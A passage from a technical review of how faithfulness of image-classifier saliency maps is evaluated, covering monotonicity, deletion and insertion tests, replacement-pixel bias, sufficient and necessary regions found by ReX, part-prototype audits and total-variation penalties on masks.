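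Hiding the leaf from the full picture raises the classifier's score by 0.10, which is another violation of unmasking monotonicity. Both tests use this change as an input, but the rank correlation ignores its sign. SaCo keeps the sign and still gives the map a perfect score, because the patch with the lowest attribution also has the lowest effect. A map can therefore earn a perfect SaCo score by correctly marking a patch that counts against the label. SaCo measures how well the map fits the classifier, and a map can fit well even if the classifier violates unmasking monotonicity.

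These tests also check very few combinations of patches. In an image of 196 patches, hiding one patch at a time takes 196 runs, and none of them measures a patch's effect when most of the others are hidden.

### Does a single ranked map presuppose monotonicity?

Møller and colleagues say that any single ranked heatmap assumes a form of monotonicity in which the best region of each size lies inside the best region of the next larger size. They prove that if this holds, the pixel order with the largest insertion area also gives the best region at every size.

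Their claim is correct if the reader takes the top 10% of the map to be the best region of that size, and likewise for every other percentage. Each set of top pixels contains every smaller one, so a ranking can match the best regions only if they are nested too. But Shapley values and gradients are not meant to identify the best regions, so they can be correct even if those regions are not nested.

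Finding the order with the largest area doesn't require the property either. In the earlier variant of the bird where the wing and leaf together score 0.95, the best regions aren't nested. The order head, wing, leaf still has the largest insertion area, 0.80, even though its top pair scores only 0.90. The ranking is then a compromise between the best regions of different sizes. Møller and colleagues accept this and say their method remains reasonable when monotonicity fails.

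Nested best regions are also a different property from unmasking monotonicity. The original bird has nested best regions but isn't monotonic under unmasking. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the head scores 0.5 alone, the wing and the leaf score 0.4 each, the head with either one scores 0.6, the wing and leaf together score 0.9, and the full picture scores 0.95. Revealing a patch never lowers the score, but the best pair is the wing and leaf, which leaves out the head, the best single patch. So even a reader who takes the map as a list of best regions isn't assuming that showing more of the image always helps.

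### Agreement on real classifiers

In an early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found very little agreement between the tests, using measures of reliability from psychological testing. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. They also included an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network.

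Three tests graded the maps. Two changed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the effects with the attributions. Each test ran twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset's mean colour and once with random colours.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a test ranks the methods from image to image, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the best map for a particular image.

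Different tests also gave different results for the same maps. The correlation between the single-pixel test and the test that starts with the most important pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. The two tests that change many pixels, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important, correlated at 0.11 to 0.77. If they agreed, the correlation should be negative, because a large drop is good in the first test and bad in the second. The positive values probably arise because some images lose their label easily whichever pixels change.

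When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector scored best. It ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Gradient times input and SHAP did worse than a random order. Both give some pixels negative attributions, so the pixels replaced first were those that counted against the label. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one small network, so they present these results only as a demonstration that such tests can be unreliable.

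Wu and colleagues found a similar split on larger networks. They compared SaCo with four older measures that delete pixels cumulatively, using ten saliency methods, three datasets and three vision transformers. SaCo's correlations with the other measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. SaCo clearly measures something different, but we can't tell from a low correlation which measure is closer to faithfulness. The older four may also agree partly because they all delete pixels cumulatively.

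Some tests agree. Møller and colleagues measured how much of an image they had to black out, in order of importance, before the label changed. On ConvNeXt this took 21% of the image with Ra-NEM, 44% with RISE (a method that scores many randomly masked copies of the image) and 53% with integrated gradients. The three methods rank in the same order on the insertion and deletion curves. Ra-NEM has an advantage on those curves because Møller and colleagues trained it to do well on them, so the blackout test is useful support for the ranking. It isn't fully independent, though, because it also blacks out pixels in ranked order.

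### Disagreement without measurement error

Tests can also disagree when every measurement is exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an example model that has four features and a full score of 20. Hiding the first feature lowers the score by 12, the second by 3, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1.

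They compare three maps on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each attribution and the actual effect of hiding that feature. Sufficiency is the score lost when only the two top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the score lost when those two disappear. (Wu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for nearly the opposite test, which removes the least important pixels first.)

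| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one criterion. The first feature adds 12 when the other three are present, but the model scores only 1 when just the first and second are present, so the first feature's effect depends heavily on the third and fourth. The model has unmasking monotonicity, because revealing a feature never lowers its score. The tests can therefore disagree even when the classifier is perfectly monotonic.

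Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because a heatmap can mean different things. It can mean that the marked features are enough for the classifier's answer, that the answer depends on them, or that the heatmap's values predict the effect of changes. They reconstruct eight existing criteria and trace the differences to three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. On this view, the choice of test should depend on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to crop a photograph without losing the label needs to know which features are enough to keep it, while someone who suspects that the classifier relies on a watermark needs to know what happens when the watermark is removed.

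In another of their examples, about refused loans, the axioms conflict with a test. Two risk factors raise the model's output by 4, but only when both are present. Two others raise it by 3 and 2.5 on their own. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, but removing the factors one at a time lowers the output by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The rank correlation between these two lists is −0.78. These Shapley values therefore get a strongly negative score on a test called "monotonicity", even though exact Shapley values have attribution monotonicity and this model has unmasking monotonicity.

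Removing features one at a time can also miss the effect of two features when either is enough to raise the output. If a classifier can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing, for example, removing just one changes nothing, so the test measures no effect for either. SaCo and the rank correlation would then penalise a map that marked both.

### How the replacement pixels bias the result

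All of these tests alter the image, and the altered image may look unlike anything in the network's training data. A drop in the score can then come from the replacement pixels instead of the missing information. Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels makes the image look more natural, but it can leave enough information for the network to recover what was hidden.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways of replacing pixels in pet photographs, ImageNet images and brain scans, with three convolutional networks for each dataset. The first set the pixels to zero, and the second interpolated their values from nearby pixels. The third, which they proposed, took the values from an adversarial copy of the image. They made this copy by changing the image in ten steps, each of which increased the network's error. They limited the changes to a size that would reduce accuracy to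 about chance if the copy replaced the whole image.

The test hid increasing shares of the pixels, up to half, starting with those the saliency map ranked most important. The table gives the average accuracy lost, as a share of the loss when every pixel is hidden. Higher values should indicate better maps.

| Map | Zero | Interpolation | Adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
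| Gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |

When hidden pixels are replaced with zeros, hiding random pixels already does about three quarters of the possible damage, which leaves a good saliency map little room to do better. Integrated gradients ranks first in this test, and Grad-CAM does no better than random. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM ranks above both gradient methods. Grad-CAM also leads with zeros, by 0.555 to 0.394 for integrated gradients, if the methods are scored by the difference between hiding the most and the least important pixels.

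Hsieh and colleagues used two checks to decide which replacement is most reliable. The first takes a random map and compares the effect of hiding its highest-ranked pixels with that of hiding its lowest-ranked ones. They treat a large gap as a sign of bias. On images, the average gap was 0.000 for the adversarial copy, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for interpolation. This check can't reveal much, because both ends of a random ranking are random samples of pixels, so the expected gap is zero for any replacement, however much damage it does.

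The second check, which is more informative, ranks the saliency methods once by hiding the most important pixels and once by hiding the least important, then correlates the two rankings. When zeros replaced the hidden pixels, the correlation was negative in six of the nine settings and never rose above 0.36. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 with the adversarial copy and from −0.02 to 0.82 with interpolation. The adversarial copy gave the highest correlation in five settings and interpolation in the other four, including all three on ImageNet.

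That is good evidence against using zeros, but it doesn't settle which alternative to use. Hsieh and colleagues note that interpolation can give consistent rankings simply because it leaves useful information in the image. Pixels from the adversarial copy push the network towards an error, so the test measures where the network is vulnerable to small adversarial changes, which may not be the parts of the image its answer was based on.

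### Removing patches without replacing them

Vision transformers can hide parts of an image without replacing pixels. They process an image as patches that exchange information through attention, and attention masking excludes hidden patches from this exchange. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three ordinary pixel replacements on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The dataset had 1,022 scans labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and 116 of them were used for testing.

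The table gives areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients at each position.

| Map | Black | Image's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
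| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best methods beat a random map by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The black used was far darker than anything in the test scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange values themselves. With attention masking, the gap between random and the best methods is 0.176.

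Poolpol and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The same two methods lead in all four columns, and although they swap places, their 95% confidence intervals overlap each time. The biggest change is in whether the test distinguishes a good map from a random one. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test scans, and nobody knows whether a stronger one would give the same ranking.

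The study also found a source of unfair comparison separate from masking. Some methods explain a particular class, while maps based on attention alone are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random. A method can therefore look more faithful because its maps are specific to the class whose probability the test measures.

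### Retraining and planted features

An older remedy is to retrain the network on the masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the hidden pixels must have held the useful information. To show how this can go wrong, Li and colleagues hid 70% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image in two ways. One mask covered a circle in the centre, where the object usually is, and the other covered the centre and a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class.

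Both masks removed most of the object, and the original network's accuracy fell to 0.24 and 0.29. After retraining, accuracy was 0.88 with the second mask and 0.60 with the first (0.66 in the figure caption). The network retrained with the second mask had learned to infer the class from the mask's position. A saliency method whose masks have a different shape for each class could score poorly for the same reason, even if it had found all the right pixels.

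Another approach is to plant features that are known to determine the class and check whether saliency maps highlight them. Li and colleagues built two such datasets from CIFAR-100, one with small square watermarks and one with stripes across the image. For each dataset, they designed a crude method that used the known shape of the planted feature. Each method put more than 90% of its attribution on the planted features of its own dataset, but at most 60% on those of the other. In another test, which filled hidden pixels by interpolation, the method designed for squares beat Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant on the watermarked images but came last on the ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

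## Can part of an image be both sufficient and necessary for the classification?

Part of an image can be both sufficient and necessary for its label. In the three-patch example, the classifier outputs "bird" when only the head is visible, and it no longer does when only the head is missing. But it also doesn't output "bird" when only the head and the leaf are visible, so whether the head is sufficient depends on what else is shown. The size of such a region also depends on whether it must reproduce only the label or also the classifier's original score. In experiments by Kelly and Chockler, about 4% of an image was enough for the label, but matching the score took more than half.

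### Six kinds of region

Kelly and Chockler call the image that each test starts from its context. The test for sufficiency in one context starts from a fully hidden image, and the test for necessity starts from the full image. Sufficiency in many contexts can cover different fillings behind the region as well as different visible parts. Each definition also requires that no smaller region inside the chosen one passes the same test.

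| Kind of region | Test | Regions that qualify for the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient in one context | Keeps the label with everything else hidden | Head |
| Sufficient in all contexts | Keeps the label whatever else is visible | Head and wing together |
| Necessary | Hiding it from the full picture loses the label | Head; wing |
| Complete in one context | Necessary, and sufficient in one context | Head |
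| Complete in all contexts | Necessary, and sufficient in all contexts | Head and wing together |
| Complete with the original score | Complete in one context, and scores exactly as much as the full picture | Head, wing and leaf together |

The head and wing together are sufficient for the classification because the label stays the same with the leaf (a score of 0.80) or without it (0.90). Each is also necessary, since the score falls to 0.35 without the head and to 0.45 without the wing.

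Necessity also depends on the context. If the leaf is already hidden, the wing isn't necessary, because hiding it too leaves only the head, which is enough to keep the label. Kelly and Chockler see no natural way to extend necessity to several contexts, so they define it only for the full image.

They state that every image has regions of all these kinds, because the whole image always qualifies. However, the whole image is necessary only if the classifier gives the blank picture a different label. If it also labels a plain black picture "bird", hiding the whole image doesn't change the label. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that the only sufficient explanation in that case is the empty set.

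### Adjustment pixels and the remaining image

Adjustment pixels are those that a complete explanation still needs to match the original score. For the bird, the leaf is the adjustment because it lowers the score of the head and wing to that of the full picture.

In the photograph of the wash basin, the adjustment pixels also lower the score, and the resulting region covers 82% of the image. Yet ResNet50 labels the adjustment pixels "wash basin" when given them alone. Pixels can therefore support a class on their own and still lower its score when added to a region that already shows it clearly.

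Kelly and Chockler also look at the label the classifier gives the image once the complete explanation is hidden. The label is "leaf beetle" for the ladybug, "toilet seat" for the wash basin, and "guenon", another monkey, for a colobus monkey. The hidden region in the colobus image covered the muzzle, so they conclude that ResNet50 used the muzzle to tell the two species apart.

The colobus example also shows that necessity depends on the list of classes. With the muzzle hidden, ResNet50 still classifies the image as some kind of monkey. If the list had a single class for all monkeys, hiding the muzzle might not have changed the label, in which case the muzzle would not have been necessary.

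### Sufficient and necessary regions that don't overlap

Kelly and Chockler prove that if a classifier has the label form of unmasking monotonicity, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. Suppose a sufficient region S and a necessary region T had no pixels in common. Hiding only T would leave S and the rest of the image visible. Monotonicity would then guarantee the label because S is sufficient, but the label would have to change because T is necessary. Both can't be true, so S and T must overlap.

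The bird example violates this because the head is sufficient and the wing is necessary, but the two do not overlap. The proof fails for the image with only the wing hidden, which shows the head and leaf and scores 0.45.

The converse also holds, so every classifier that lacks the label form of monotonicity has such a pair. If a region keeps the label and a larger region around it loses it, then the area outside the larger region contains a necessary region that doesn't overlap the original one. The ladybug photograph must therefore contain such a pair, as Kelly and Chockler note.

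In any classifier, a region that is sufficient in all contexts overlaps every necessary region. Otherwise, hiding only the necessary region would leave the sufficient region fully visible, and the classification would not change. For example, the bird's head and wing together overlap both necessary patches.

Two complete explanations of the same image therefore always overlap in a monotonic classifier, but in other classifiers they can be entirely separate. If the bird's wing had scored 0.60 alone instead of 0.40, it would have been sufficient as well as necessary. The head and the wing would then each have been a complete explanation, even though they don't overlap.

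### Two lemmas that need correcting

Two of the lemmas printed in Kelly and Chockler's paper fail for the bird. One of them, Lemma 4.2, says that if the contexts include the blank picture, every region sufficient in all contexts lies inside a region sufficient in one context. For the bird, the only region sufficient in all contexts is the head and wing, which can't lie inside the head, the only region sufficient in one context.

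The correct statement is the reverse, that every region sufficient in all contexts contains one that is sufficient in a single context. The first step of the proof in the supplement is correct, since a region that keeps the label in all contexts also keeps it against the blank picture. But adding contexts makes sufficiency harder to achieve, which excludes small regions such as the head. The error is in the next step, where the region is said to be smaller because the minimality condition is stricter with several contexts. The overlap theorem doesn't use this lemma, so it is unaffected.

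In Lemma 4.7, Kelly and Chockler equate contrastive explanations with regions that are sufficient in one context. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the label while all other features keep their values. If the features are patches that are either visible or hidden, the bird has two contrastive explanations, the head and the wing. These are its necessary regions, but only the head is sufficient. The lemma should therefore equate contrastive explanations with necessary regions, as Kelly and Chockler do when they call a region "contrastive (necessary)" in a figure caption.

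People probably confuse sufficient regions with necessary ones because the theory behind these definitions calls both "causes". Chockler and colleagues prove that a sufficient region is a cause in the blank picture, where the classifier doesn't give the label because the region is hidden. A necessary region is a cause in the full picture, where the classifier gives the label because the region is visible. The two pictures can give different regions when the classifier isn't monotonic, and often even when it is.

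### A weaker meaning of necessity

The causal theory has its own necessity requirement, which is easier to meet. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern require some part of the explanation to belong to a cause of the outcome, but the rest of that cause can lie outside the explanation. In their example, three arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. No single match is necessary. The cause is all three matches together, because the forest survives only if none of them is dropped. Each match is part of that cause, so each meets the requirement.

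The same can happen with an image classifier that labels an image "bird" whenever the head or the wing is visible. The head is sufficient in every context and belongs to the joint cause "head and wing", but hiding only the head doesn't change the label. The head therefore meets the causal theory's requirement but not Kelly and Chockler's.

Chockler and Halpern prove that, for images, any region sufficient for the label in all contexts also meets the weaker requirement, provided that some setting of the pixels changes the label and that changing one pixel doesn't change the others. Kelly and Chockler's complete explanations are more demanding, because removing the region must change the label.

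Chockler and Halpern also say that sufficiency in every context is a strong requirement that often isn't met in practice. They therefore allow partial explanations, which need to keep the label only with a certain probability. The bird's head keeps the label in three of the four combinations of the other two patches, so if these combinations are equally likely, the head is sufficient with probability 0.75.

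### How ReX looks for a sufficient region

One run of the classifier can show that a region is sufficient, but showing that no smaller region inside it is also sufficient may require testing every subset. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a region is a minimal sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. Finding one smaller sufficient region inside it disproves minimality, but no known method can efficiently confirm in every case that none exists.

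Their proof turns a logical formula into a classifier. The classifier gives the full image the label if the formula is false when all its variables are true. It gives a partly hidden image the label if the visible features make the formula true. The full image is then a minimal explanation exactly when no assignment of values to its variables makes the formula true, and deciding that is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Kelly and Chockler extend the result to necessary and complete explanations.

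Minimality is hard to check because monotonicity does not hold. If a classifier had the label form of monotonicity and some smaller part of a region kept the label, the region would also keep it with some single pixel removed. Removing each pixel on its own would then be enough to check minimality.

ReX therefore approximates:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden rectangles and notes which combinations keep the label.
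3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility between 0 and 1.
4. It takes the smallest combination that kept the label and cuts its rectangles into four again, one at a time, while leaving the others visible. It stops when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and averages the results into a map.
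6. Starting from a fully hidden image, it reveals pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest until the label appears. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

The final step guarantees that the region is sufficient against the chosen baseline, but Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that the region may not be minimal. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. They say this assumption can fail in principle, especially for adversarial images, but that they haven't seen it fail in practice.

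The bird example shows how ReX can return a patch the explanation doesn't need. Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. This gives the head 1 and the other two patches 0. Their algorithm, ReX, instead uses 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that have to be hidden before hiding this one changes the label. Hiding either the head or the wing from the full picture changes the label, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1 for both. If ReX revealed the wing first, it would have to add the head as well, and it would return both patches even though the head alone is sufficient.

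Kelly and Chockler search for complete explanations by revealing pixels on a blank picture in order of responsibility while hiding the same pixels in the original. The search stops when the classifier gives the first picture the label with a high enough score and no longer gives it to the second. They describe this as an approximation of explanations that are complete in all contexts, but each step tests only two pictures. If the required score were low, the search would return the bird's head, which fails when the leaf is visible.

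### How much of the image is needed

Kelly and Chockler ran these searches on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, using about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and the Pascal VOC and ECSSD datasets. They set hidden pixels to zero. They also applied the final steps to maps from LIME and Grad-CAM, revealing pixels in the order given by each map.

Across all models and datasets, the average sufficient region covered about 4% of the image with ReX and 14% with LIME. With Grad-CAM, sufficient regions took up 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465 on Swin-T, or 5% and 61% of a 224 by 224 image. A region's size therefore depends on both the classifier and the method that ranked the pixels. Other methods' rankings gave much smaller sufficient regions for Swin-T, so the Grad-CAM result doesn't show that the network needs most of the image.

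Chockler and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger comparison. The table gives the average size of the sufficient region on ImageNet as a percentage of the image. KernelSHAP is the software name for Kernel SHAP.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
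| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX's regions cover 3% to 5% of the image on the two convolutional networks, but on the vision transformer the averages range from 14% to 22% across the four datasets. Chockler and colleagues give only the 3% to 5% range in their summary.

The two methods with sum completeness need the largest regions on both convolutional networks, but on the vision transformer Grad-CAM needs larger ones. This is weak evidence against Shapley values. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion areas on ResNet50 were nearly equal (0.25 and 0.26), as they would be for a random order of pixels. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, and the default number of samples may have been far too small for so many pixels.

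Their insertion curves also provide evidence about unmasking monotonicity. They divided each curve by the full image's score, so an area above 1 means the partly revealed versions scored higher on average than the full image. ReX's average area on ResNet50 was 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.22 on both Pascal VOC and ECSSD. The score form of monotonicity must therefore fail for some images in each dataset, not just for the wash basin, although a few images with low original scores could account for much of the average.

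Kelly and Chockler needed far more of the image to match the original score, about 53% with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. The choice of ranking mattered much less, and the differences between methods were much smaller than the standard deviations, which were around 30% of the image.

The search stops only when the score matches the original to four decimal places. If adding one pixel moves the score from just below the target to just above it, the region keeps growing. A looser match, such as within 1% of the original score, would probably need fewer pixels, so these figures don't show that half of a typical image contributes to the answer.

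### Differences between architectures

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the three models of each type, the table gives the range of average region sizes and the accuracy on the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Architecture | Sufficient region, % of image | Accuracy, % |
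|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1 | 88.0–89.4 |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5.4–7.0 | 89.0–89.4 |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6 | 87.2–90.0 |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4 | 82.8–84.2 |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0 | 80.0–84.0 |

A small sufficient region shows that the model can still produce the label when the rest of the photograph is missing. It can do this even if it uses the rest when it is there. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting, and they call the large models "myopic". But they also point out that nearly all the masked pictures are unlike the training data, so region size partly measures how well a model handles pixels set to zero. A model that handles them well will have small regions even if it normally uses the whole object.

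The regions also differ in position. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two regions. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of different architectures. The lowest value, between EVA and Inception, is partly due to size. Their regions average 5% and 23% of the image, so the coefficient couldn't go much above 0.38 even if the smaller region lay entirely inside the larger one. EVA and ConvNeXt have regions of similar size, and their coefficient is still only 0.29. But ReX returned only the top-ranked region for each model. An image can have several sufficient regions, so two models might both accept a region that ReX reported for only one of them.

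Regions were slightly larger for wrong classifications, by 2.6% of the image area after adjusting for differences between models. Region size varied much more between architectures, so it would be a poor way to detect errors.

### Testing the parts of an explanation separately

Some classifiers make decisions by comparing parts of an image with typical parts learned during training, and they report how much each part contributed. For example, they might attribute part of a bird's species classification to its wing. In a vision transformer, that evidence may not come from the wing alone, because the model exchanges information between all patches and its internal representation of the wing can also contain information about the head or the background.

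Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested this with an isolation audit. They passed each explained region through the network without the patches from the rest of the image, then combined the results using the classifier's own rule. The table shows accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The retrained classifiers had been trained on isolated regions.

| Classifier | Normal accuracy, % | All regions together, % | Each region alone, % | Each region alone, retrained, % |
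|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.5 | 83.5 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.3 | 78.3 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 22.3 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.9 | 85.5 | 56.4 | 85.1 |
| Non-parametric part prototypes | 89.2 | 87.8 | 56.5 | 80.3 |

The column for all regions together is the closest to a test of sufficiency, because it gives the accuracy when only the regions marked by the explanation are kept. Four of the five classifiers lose little accuracy there. This is unsurprising for ProtoPNet, whose regions cover the whole image, but more impressive for PDiscoFormer, whose regions cover only 23%. The fifth, ProtoViT, has regions that cover 16% of the image and are clearly insufficient.

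Most of the loss in the other four appears only when the regions can't exchange information. So a highlighted area can be sufficient as a whole even when the credit given to its individual parts is misleading.

Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that these classifiers depend heavily on information from outside each part. They also warn that the accuracy loss doesn't measure how much of the decision comes from outside the part, because isolated regions are unfamiliar inputs. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovers nearly all its accuracy on birds, so much of its original loss probably came from unfamiliarity. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT still remain far below their normal accuracy.

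A second test is close to a test of necessity. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the pixels of a part, such as a wing, with the mean colour. The five classifiers still attributed 66% to 86% of the original evidence to that part, so much of the evidence must have come from something other than the part's own pixels.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately and adds explicit terms for pairs of parts. It kept 6% of the evidence in the same test, and its accuracy was 91.9%, against 92.6% for a version that lets all patches interact. The rank correlation between a part's reported contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best competing method.

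Even with these more faithful contributions, individual parts were rarely necessary. On 60 correctly classified birds, removing a single part changed the label in only 2% of cases. The remaining parts usually provided enough evidence for the same label, so measuring each part's contribution accurately didn't identify a part that the label depended on.

The separation is also limited because IsoPartFormer uses the whole image to find the bird and divide it into parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background with one from another photograph and repeated the entire process, the prediction changed for 21.5% of the images. The contributions are therefore exact only for a given division into parts, which the background can influence.

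In a pilot study, 33 people used explanations from four methods. In one task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the one for the true species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, without correction for multiple comparisons).

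In the other task, people saw one explanation and judged whether the classifier's hidden prediction was correct. Grad-CAM did best, with a balanced accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for IsoPartFormer and 50% for guessing. The study is too small to rank the methods reliably, but it provides no evidence that IsoPartFormer's large advantage in faithfulness helped people notice its mistakes.

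## Are scattered highlighted pixels less faithful than a compact region?

Scattered pixels aren't inherently less faithful than a compact region. If a classifier responds to a scattered texture, a faithful explanation has to be scattered too. However, a method that searches for pixels by showing or hiding each one separately can arrange the gaps into a pattern that the classifier recognises but that was never in the photograph. Penalising scattered masks makes this harder, but it also prevents a mask from showing fine detail that the classifier uses.

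### How a mask can create evidence

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, describe a photograph that a network correctly labels "barn". They searched for a mask of any shape that hid as much of the photograph as possible while keeping the "barn" score high. The borders between visible and hidden pixels formed an artificial barn. The masked picture's high score is therefore poor evidence that the visible pixels produced the original label.

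Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear in the masked picture but not in the original, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unrestricted masks had extremely high scores, while the smooth masks used for extremal perturbations scored close to zero. The score measures how many edges the mask adds, but not whether the network responds to them.

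Gupta and colleagues test the response directly by making masks for wrong labels. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, the network gives "ship" a probability of at least 0.99 and "cat" at most one in 100,000. A mask made for "cat" raised that label's average score to about 0.18. This is a smaller increase than for the bird, whose mask raised "frog" to 0.71, but both scores started near zero. Both masks were made with a penalty against scattered pixels, so the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem.

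### Measuring scatter

The usual penalty is total variation, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced to saliency masks in 2017. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, write it as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

TV(m) = Σ (m(i, j) − m(i, j+1))² + Σ (m(i, j) − m(i+1, j))²

The first sum covers horizontal neighbours and the second vertical ones. If every value is 0 or 1, the formula simply counts the borders between visible and hidden pixels. These two masks each show four pixels of a 5 by 5 grid:

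```
Compact        Scattered
. . . . .      . . . . .
. # # . .      . # . # .
. # # . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . # . # .
. . . . .      . . . . .
TV = 8         TV = 16
```

The four scattered pixels have 16 borders with hidden pixels, four each, while the block has only 8 because each of its pixels has two hidden neighbours. Squaring the differences also favours soft edges. A drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the sum if it happens in one step, but 0.5 if it passes through a pixel with the value 0.5.

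### What the penalty changes

Gupta and colleagues search for a mask that minimises the negative logarithm of the label's probability, the mask's total size and its total variation. During the search, they fill the hidden area with pixels from random training photographs. They can learn a coarse mask of 56 by 56 values and enlarge it to 224 by 224, which also limits fine patterns.

The soundness score inverts the completeness ratio, dividing the label's original score by its average over the partly revealed pictures, again with a cap at 1. In the photograph of the desk, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. With a weak penalty, the mask for that label averaged 0.29, so its soundness was 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. With a penalty ten times as strong, the average was 0.15 and soundness rose to 0.89, while completeness for "desk" hardly fell.

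The table shows the same comparison over many images, with grey filling. Each score for an image is the worse of its values for the network's two most probable labels. Gupta and colleagues treated original probabilities below 0.1 as 0.1 when computing soundness, so the soundness score can't fall below 0.1.

| Dataset and mask | Penalty weight | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
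| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, full resolution | 0 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, full resolution | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, enlarged from a coarse mask | 0 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
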